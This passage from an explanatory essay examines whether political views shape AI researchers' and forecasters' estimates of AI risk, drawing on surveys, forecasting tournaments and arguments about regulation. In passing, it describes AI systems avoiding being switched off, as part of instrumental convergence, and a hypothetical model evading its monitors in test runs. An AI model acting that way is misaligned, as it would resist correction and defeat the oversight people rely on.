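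AE Studio did not report how large this effect was or in which direction it went. The measure it used ranks predictors by how useful they are and does not show whether a high score makes support more or less likely. Researchers who valued liberty more might have been less willing to support a pause, since a government would probably have to enforce it, but the ranking does not show this. Some score must come first in any such ranking, even if the differences are small. When the program predicted how promising researchers found work on controlling AI, the top score was the researchers' own self-control, which could easily be a coincidence.

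Even a strong link with liberty could reflect different values rather than different estimates of the risk, as it could for the nanotechnology scientists' views on regulation.

A more direct test would compare the risk estimates of researchers with different politics, but the number of conservatives severely limits what it could find. Statisticians describe a study's ability to detect a real difference as its power. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

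smallest gap = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of success.

| Groups compared | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 4 conservatives and 121 others | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 69 progressives and 56 others | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 400 people on each side | 0.2 standard deviations |

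A gap of 1.4 standard deviations would make the average conservative more worried, or less worried, than about 92% of the other researchers. Bao's figures imply a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between moderate liberals and moderate conservatives. If alignment researchers differed by that much, a comparison based on four conservatives would detect it only about one time in ten. Surveying more progressives would not help, because the limit comes from the small number of conservatives. With four conservatives and a million others, the smallest detectable gap would still be 1.4 standard deviations.

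Comparing progressives with everyone else is more practical. AE Studio has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether the two groups differed on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) or on whether the field was on track to solve alignment. That comparison would have about an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.35 standard deviations. It would also group libertarians, centrists and conservatives together, so differences among them could cancel out.

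### Other things that predict concern

Some other influences on researchers' views have at least as much evidence behind them as politics. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers' main worries differed greatly according to their beliefs about AGI. About half the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not agree. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. These beliefs are about what the technology can do, so they may be reasons for worrying about AI and not just characteristics of people who worry. But the survey cannot show whether the belief or the worry came first, since someone may dismiss AGI because they find talk of extinction absurd.

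Some concerns differ by gender. Among O'Donovan's respondents, 8% of women and 4% of men said bias worried them most. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed AI experts for the Pew Research Center and found that men were more optimistic about AI than women. Pew's experts were a broad group, drawn from 21 conferences that covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. But the finding fits Bao's, in which men expected more benefits than their colleagues did but saw similar risks. AE Studio also found that female alignment researchers were slightly less inclined to think of alignment as a matter of control. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in that survey, so the field could overlook objections that women are more likely to raise, as well as conservative ones.

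Views of risk also seem to vary by employer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% of university researchers), and almost none named environmental damage. As with the industry toxicologists, the survey cannot show whether the employer caused the difference.

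Some of these smaller differences may be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues had 51 categories of worry and five characteristics to compare, which allows up to 255 tests. If they ran them all and there were no real effects, about 13 would still be significant at the 5% level. The gap between company and university researchers over hype is far too strong to attribute to chance, but a smaller one over jobs (9% and 7%) might be due to it. Optimism was among the five characteristics, but the paper reports no result for it.

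#### Familiarity with the arguments

Some people in AI safety think sceptics have simply not encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, and 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name.

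Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). The contrast was larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this concept well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

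Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9% of the experts were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also attended. They knew the concepts well and were far more worried than the others. Because the correlation is weak (−0.23), a few people like this could produce much of it, even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else.

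Field's survey also included an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The warnings did not clearly change the experts' views. But only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so a comparison of two texts would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment also tested only the effect of reading a short extract, which is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

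Field did not ask about politics, so the survey cannot show whether familiarity or ideology better predicts views of risk. It does suggest a source of disagreement with no obvious connection to party. The experts tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent with drives of its own, and this view was associated with their answers to several other questions. Two researchers with identical politics could therefore disagree about almost every technical step of a threat model.

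### Assumptions built into the questions

Surveys can give very different impressions of how worried AI researchers are. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation concerned with existential risk, asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Field, roughly 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yet only 3% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their main worry.

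The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things, but each question makes an assumption. AI Impacts assumed that researchers could usefully forecast extinction, and it required a number even from people who had never thought about it, so an answer like 10% may look more considered than it is. O'Donovan and colleagues assumed that a person's main worry is a good guide to what matters, although someone with five serious worries could report only one.

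Researchers who use free-text answers also have to decide which worries to group together. O'Donovan and colleagues counted existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%) separately. Together they total 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. At 12%, the combined group would be ahead of malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6%. But malicious use could just as reasonably be combined with misuse, which would bring it to about 20%. The data support both "3% fear extinction most" and "up to 12% are most worried about advanced AI and its control", and the choice of headline depends on what the authors think is important.

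O'Donovan and colleagues say that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines the value of its findings, and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, has replied to questions about its methods, and O'Donovan and colleagues recommend her reply as interesting. An organisation's mission or its funders' interests could affect which questions it asks and who answers them. That is a good reason to check the wording and the response rate, but it does not show that the answers are wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey can't show this either, because they did not ask respondents for a probability of extinction.

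They are not neutral on the question. They present their 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, and conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology. That outlook gave them as much reason to prefer an open-ended question about worries as AI Impacts had to prefer a direct question about extinction.

An experiment could measure how much the wording matters. Dreksler and colleagues did this on a small scale by randomly assigning people to give either probabilities for fixed dates or dates for fixed probabilities. The median forecasts did not differ significantly. Their invitations also mentioned AI without revealing the specific topic, so people with strong opinions about machine consciousness were less likely to be overrepresented. Critics and supporters of the AI Impacts survey could use the same methods to test whether its question about extinction inflates concern.

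### Comparison with the American public

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked large samples of Americans to rate scientists on qualities such as credibility, caution and lack of bias. Ideology was strongly associated with opinions of climate scientists, explaining 31% of the variation in 2023. It explained 7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

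| Scientists rated | Year | Variation explained by ideology | Gap between liberals and conservatives (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 2023 | 31% | 1.32 |
| Scientists in general | 2025 | 17% | 0.85 |
| AI scientists | 2024 | 7% | 0.48 |
| AI scientists | 2025 | 2% | 0.28 |

Liberals viewed all three groups more favourably. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science and science in general, but not of AI research. People rated AI scientists lower than the other groups, particularly for creating unintended consequences. Walter and colleagues found that Americans on the left and right shared much of this distrust.

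These ratings measure trust in scientists rather than beliefs about danger, so they aren't directly comparable to Bao's figures. A liberal might trust AI scientists and still expect companies to misuse what those scientists build. But the ratings do suggest that in early 2025, Americans' politics did not yet predict their opinion of AI scientists as well as it predicted their opinion of climate scientists. Researchers who follow American politics would have had fewer signals from their own side about what to believe about AI.

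The newest evidence shows little sign of change. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and concluded that AI was still not a polarized issue, although partisans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* covers a study of how Americans expect AI to affect prices, product quality and jobs, but its headline warns of a future partisan conflict.

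The Wisconsin survey took place in October 2025, before AI became a major subject of campaign spending in the 2026 elections. If the parties have since adopted clear positions, AI researchers may now feel more pressure to agree with their own side than they did when Bao surveyed them in 2022. Repeating Bao's survey would show whether the link with ideology has grown stronger. Whoever repeats it could also ask respondents for the probability of each step in a threat model, including the technical steps, and recruit enough conservatives and libertarians to compare them with other respondents.

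## Forecasters' politics, accuracy and estimates of AI risk

A survey can show that people with different politics expect different things of AI, but finding out who is right requires forecasts precise enough to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from political experts. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) gives two examples of his questions: whether Italy's government debt would be between 70% and 90% of GDP in December 1998, and whether Saddam Hussein would be president of Iraq at the end of 2002.

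The usual way to score a forecast like these is the Brier score, which measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a new AI law will take effect on time scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Overstating confidence makes the average score worse, because a person who believes the chance is 80% would average 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

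A good average score requires calibration and discrimination, and Tetlock measured both. When a well-calibrated expert calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. An expert with good discrimination gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

### Ideology and style of thinking

Tetlock found no significant relationship between experts' accuracy and their left–right position, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock used the name hedgehogs for experts who applied one big idea to everything and were quick to call events certain or impossible, and foxes for those who combined ideas from several places and changed their minds more readily. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, according to Collins' *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Hedgehogs did slightly worse than random guessing.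 Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes a simple extrapolation of past trends, though the margin was not wide, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

Politics could still have distorted the forecasts, because a Brier score ignores the direction of an error. Suppose that half of all new regulations cost more than officials predicted. A libertarian who gives every regulation a 70% chance of exceeding its predicted cost will average 0.29, and so will a progressive who gives every one 30%. A study that compared only their scores would find no effect of ideology, even though their biases are opposite and someone who said 50% each time would score better than both. Tetlock's moderates did do somewhat better than his extremists. That could be because politics distorted forecasts at both ends of the political spectrum, or simply because extremists were more likely to be hedgehogs.

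There is also anecdotal evidence of opposite biases. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberal political advisers in the 1980s were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool, while conservative advisers were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups explained away their wrong predictions when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two standard excuses, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. In the argument about AI, someone who predicted a disaster can say that luck prevented it, and someone who predicted that progress would stall can say that the stall is coming.

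*Predicting progress* reports on a more recent tournament, in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations over three years. Here too, political ideology was of limited help in identifying the accurate forecasters. But neither tournament was about AI, and the objection about opposite biases applies to any comparison of overall accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

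From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the largest tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. It rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

The two groups disagreed widely about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Four months of discussion did little to bring the groups together, which suggests that they disagreed about what the evidence meant and not only in their starting assumptions. (The Institute later brought people from each side together in an adversarial collaboration, a study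 that opponents design and run jointly.)

Politics could be part of the explanation, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's participants by expertise and accuracy and doesn't report their political views. The closest substitute is attendance at effective altruism meetups. About 42% of the experts had attended one, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists lean left, but they also spend more time than most people on arguments about AI risk, so this difference can't separate the effects of politics from those of familiarity with the arguments. The difference may also arise because people who already fear extinction are more likely to become experts on it.

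### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests of its abilities. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
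| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes all depended on how fast AI improved in general, so it is fairer to treat them as one or two surprises than as four. If they were independent, the experts' combined probability for all four would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

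These errors don't seem political, since they concerned technical matters and both groups erred in the same direction. Participants also made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

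In all these results, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. That pattern is a simpler explanation than a political one in which left-leaning forecasters hoped for green technology and disliked AI. People who expect a technology to advance quickly may be more likely to study it, while superforecasters tend to start from how slowly things usually change. Their approach works well on most questions but failed on AI. To show that politics also played a part, the Institute would need to find that left-wing and right-wing participants with similar expertise made different errors.

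### Who underestimated AI after 2022

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some stake in this conclusion. He also lists his own mistakes. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September.

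Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic about its speed, but only a little. Todd thinks a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. These leaders profit when people believe in rapid progress, but a stake in the answer can come with inside knowledge that improves a forecast. By the logic of many accusations in this debate, their forecasts should have been among the worst.

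Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. The large errors so far have therefore been in forecasts of what the technology can do, which politics influences less.

### Whether different people moved the same way

Much of Todd's comparison uses the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement among experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

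The panel sometimes repeats a question, which can show how people respond to the same news. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

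| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups raised their estimates, and the gap between experts and superforecasters halved, as one would expect if those two groups differed mainly in their starting assumptions. The public's estimates rose only slightly, perhaps because most people had seen less of the evidence.

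About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one, which the averages don't show. If those who lowered their estimates shared a political outlook, that would be a reason to look for distortion, or for a third factor such as distrust of AI companies' announcements. The Institute did not break these results down by politics. The scale also measures importance, not danger, so two people could both choose level 9 while one expected prosperity and the other catastrophe.

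#### The revisions of November 2026

The largest recent revision came from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when a company would rather keep its AI systems than a team of the world's best human AI researchers. In August, even the member who expected this soonest, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. In November, everyone who wrote the update thought it likely to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

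Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If a rival model had put it at 40%, METR's estimate would favour the rival by at least ten to one, so a big change of mind was reasonable. The size of the change should depend on how much one trusts an estimate that covers a single company and has such a wide range.

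The same post calls for an urgent pause in AI development, so a critic might suspect that its authors wanted evidence for one. Their record doesn't fit a constant bias towards alarm. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, which they later revised to 75%. Their later model instead underestimated the pace of progress. They published both errors, which is closer to how Tetlock's foxes behaved than his hedgehogs. They may still have scrutinised the METR report less than they would have scrutinised one that found no acceleration, since nobody ran that comparison.

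Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel and the AI Futures Project both exist because their members worry about catastrophe, and they probably drew on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weak evidence of how people with opposing politics would respond. The shift among superforecasters on the expert panel is better evidence, because many of them had been sceptical of rapid progress.

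### Whether forecasting changes people's politics

Making forecasts may itself weaken political bias. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested this in an experiment published in 2019. They recruited people for a months-long tournament, then randomly assigned some to make forecasts and others to a control group that made none. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether Donald Trump would announce within his first 100 days as president that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

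Harford reports that by the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, forecasting explains this better than the kind of person who enjoys tournaments, provided that people did not drop out of the two groups for different reasons. The abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), suggests how forecasting might have this effect. Someone who believes that a president will start a ruinous trade war, or that the president will rescue factory workers, has to turn that belief into probabilities and think about how the less likely outcome could come about.

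More moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate, as Harford also points out. The participants were also not AI researchers, and nobody knows whether months of forecasting would moderate a specialist's views on a subject their career depends on. If taking part does make people more moderate, organisers of studies of forecasters' politics should ask about political views before the first forecast, because asking afterwards could hide differences that existed at the start. Experienced superforecasters may already have become more moderate before a study begins.

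### What a track record cannot test

A good record on benchmarks has not so far helped identify the people whose estimates of catastrophe deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the 2022 participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. With 169 participants, the Institute had a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2, but 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so it could have missed a real connection.

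The tournament's organisers have suggested that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. They support this with their finding that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern could be a sign of distortion, but a careful person would also forecast this way if their threat model required AI systems much more capable than those of 2022.

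Waiting for the long-term outcomes would hardly help show which group forecasts better. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% will have turned out only slightly better than the experts' 3%, because both groups thought survival very likely. The likelihood ratio is 99.62% divided by 97%, or about 1.03, so someone who started out trusting both groups equally would end the century about 51% confident in the superforecasters.

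Questions about capabilities will resolve much sooner. One, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 can be checked even earlier. But someone who correctly forecasts when AI will surpass its makers, and so how soon a danger could arise, can still be wrong about whether such a system would pursue harmful goals or whether a company would notice in time.

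Forecasters could also predict some other steps in a threat model that could have outcomes within a few years, such as how often companies will release models that have failed a safety test, how often regulators will intervene, and how often new models will show a specified dangerous behaviour under agreed conditions. If forecasters' errors about the models' behaviour leaned in the direction of their politics, that would be much stronger evidence of distortion than any forecasting tournament has yet produced.

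## Regulation and trust in companies

Forecasters who agreed on every probability in a threat model could still disagree about regulation. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a useful one, and people weigh those effects differently. Someone's views on regulation are therefore a poor guide to how large they think the risk is.

A simple way to make such decisions is to compare the cost of acting, C, with the harm that acting would avert, H. If the harm has probability p, acting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, which means:

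act if p > C / H

Suppose Priya and Tom agree that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and that a six-month delay would prevent it. Priya thinks the disaster would be 100 times as bad as the delay, so her threshold for supporting the delay is a 1% chance of disaster, and she supports it. Tom thinks the disaster would be 20 times as bad, so his threshold is 5%, and he opposes the delay. Politics may explain this difference, for example if Tom cares more about economic freedom, but neither has misjudged any evidence. The threshold also depends on how well the policy works. If the delay would prevent only half of such disasters, Priya's threshold would rise to 2% and she would be undecided.

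In the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a libertarian essay posted on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both study AI risk, discussed how much a one-year pause in AI development would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to be worthwhile. Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of people died each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths, a year's delay would let roughly that share of people die, so the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Both accepted this threshold but disagreed about how well a pause would work. Kokotajlo thought that a pause just as AGI arrived would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, so he doubted that any policy could achieve that much, though he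 found it plausible that a pause could exceed the 0.7-point threshold. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would set the threshold much lower, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a year's delay would affect them very little.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid weighing this risk. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, a researcher who announces that an AI model is safe has made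 a value judgement about how much doubt is acceptable.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the people who have to act. He pointed out that a scientist can't foresee every use of a result, since the same vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the two uses call for different standards. Jeffrey's advice is good for anyone who writes threat models. If a researcher reports a probability of 2%, Priya and Tom can each apply their own threshold without having to share the researcher's values.

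Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the claim that the probability is 2%. Heather Douglas's stronger reply, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that scientists have to make such choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of the chemical dioxin, for example, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks missing a poison.

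People who test AI models face the same choice. Suppose a model clearly tries to evade its monitors in 6 of 200 tests and does something ambiguous in another 10. The rate is 3% without the ambiguous cases and 8% with them. Jeffrey's policymaker would receive one of these figures, and the researcher might have chosen it based on how bad they think it is to miss a danger.

Douglas thinks values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but may not take the place of evidence. A researcher can count the ambiguous tests because missing a danger would be very harmful, as long as readers know about the choice. But a researcher who calls an innocent action sabotage because a high figure would help pass a bill is distorting the evidence. Outsiders may find it hard to tell these two researchers apart. Publishing both rates would help and would preserve most of what is attractive in Jeffrey's proposal,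 but nobody can publish every alternative to every small choice.

### Where trust enters the estimate

Trust affects the probabilities in a threat model as well as the threshold for acting on them. In the five-step threat model at the start, Analysts A and B reached very different totals only because they expected different things of companies and regulators. An analyst's estimate of the chance that managers will heed a warning from their own staff also depends on how much the analyst trusts the company.

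Trust in regulators can even determine whether someone expects a rule to reduce risk or increase it. Suppose Priya and Tom still agree that the risk without regulation is 2%. They also agree that a competent regulator would halve it, while a bad one would raise it by half, perhaps by protecting careless firms from safer competitors. Priya puts the chance of a competent regulator at 80%, and Tom puts it at 40%.

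| | Chance of a competent regulator | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 80% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Tom | 40% | 2% | 2.2% |

Tom should oppose this rule even if it costs nothing and even if he cares about the disaster as much as Priya does. They disagree about how regulators behave, and the history of other industries is relevant evidence.

AI safety researchers disagree with one another in this way. In the comments on the same essay, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% had been natural allies of people who put it above 80%, but he doubted that the alliance would last. He thought the rules the more worried group wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI systems do what people intend.

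Kokotajlo replied that he also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their most advanced systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, thought AGI would make totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason. Ngo and Dai both feared the state but drew opposite conclusions, so we can't infer which policy a researcher prefers from their distrust of government.

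### The political arguments

#### Libertarian arguments

Tabarrok argues that governments have little reason to care about extinction, because most of the harm would fall on people who live outside their borders or after the next election. They do have reasons to compete militarily. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while building nuclear weapons, and Tabarrok expects them to treat AI similarly, slowing its beneficial uses and speeding up the most dangerous ones. He adds that even successful campaigns can backfire. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, and the permits those laws require now delay wind and solar projects.

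One reader asked why anyone would trust companies with the problem instead, since companies care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the distant future, because it affects what their property is worth today. A farmer about to retire has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm.

Dean Ball, another writer with libertarian views, explains in *Before Leviathan Wakes* why this answer works for ordinary losses but not for catastrophes. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion, so the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have too little reason to spend money on preventing the largest disasters.

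Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, begins the essay by describing himself as a classical liberal and a conservative who regards the state as a tragic necessity. He opposes almost all regulation of AI, including pauses and bans, and is sceptical that AI will cause extinction. But he thinks the state should manage the risk of people using AI to cause catastrophes. Besides the argument about bankruptcy, he reasons that defence is one of the state's main purposes, and that security agencies will try to seize control of AI once they see that it can be a weapon. He therefore wants to define a limited role for the state in advance, with private institutions between the state and the companies.

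Declaring a prior this way helps readers decide which claims to check most carefully. Ball's support for some regulation goes against his general preference, so it is probably not wishful thinking. His scepticism about extinction suits that preference, and the essay gives almost no argument for it. That doesn't make it wrong, but readers have more reason to ask for evidence there. Ball also accuses his own side of something close to distortion, writing that most libertarians who fear state control of AI have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist. This is one insider's impression, but Ball had no political reason to want it to be true.

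Some libertarians think their principles justify much more restraint. In their view, a company that exposes people to a risk of death without their consent has taken something from them, like a factory that fills its neighbours' air with lead. It should compensate them in advance, because nobody could collect the money after an extinction. Even if the risk were 1% and each of eight billion lives were worth only $1 million, the company would owe $80 trillion. No company could pay that, so none could go ahead. This argument doesn't assume that regulators are wise, but someone would still have to measure the risk and enforce the debt, and it is hard to see who could do that without powers much like a state's.

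#### Left-wing and conservative arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a left-wing case in *Artificial Power* (2025), by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. They argue that a few companies already control much of what AI depends on, such as computing power and data, and that these companies use the promise of AGI to win public support and avoid accountability. They want rules that limit the companies' power over workers and the public. Someone could accept all this and still think extinction very unlikely, but the argument affects a threat model because firms with that much power are harder for a regulator to stop. It would distort the threat model if it led someone to conclude that AGI must be far away because companies profit from saying it is close.

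Conservatives who want caution often start from what AI might destroy. Senator Josh Hawley argued at the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that AI's development was benefiting a rich elite at the expense of working people. Others on the right fear that AI companions will replace marriage, or that AI tutors will teach children the values of the companies that made them. These fears rest on the principle that people who want to change inherited institutions should have to show that the change is safe. People who hold this principle will usually be quick to support delaying AI, since a delay preserves a way of life they value and the losses AI might cause may be permanent. The same principle is also a reason not to create a powerful new agency, and Ball's conservative side distrusts all top-down projects to remake the world.

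Positions on these arguments only partly follow the left-right divide. Hawley and the AI Now Institute both object to the power of AI companies. Ball and Tabarrok both distrust the state but disagree about regulating catastrophic risks.

### What surveys show about party and regulation

If people who dislike regulation tended to play down AI's dangers, Republicans and Democrats should disagree roughly as much about AI's effects as about rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 about six months after it.

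Republican and Democratic officials differed significantly on only two of 17 questions about what AI would do by 2050. Those two were about physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic on both. The parties differed significantly on 13 of 15 policies, with Democrats more supportive. A shortage of data can't easily explain the smaller difference on AI's effects, since each official answered at least half of those questions but only a third of the policy questions. However, several of the policies, such as a universal basic income and higher corporate taxes, would have divided the parties without any mention of AI.

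Support for regulating AI also rose between the two surveys:

| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support for regulation rose more among Republican officials, although the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. Officials' expectations of AI's effects did not change significantly over the same period, so their support seems to have risen for some other reason, perhaps because AI felt more urgent. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year, so they could not follow individuals, and they did not ask about extinction. But the results suggest that party can shape people's views of regulation without much affecting what they expect from AI.

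#### Competition with China

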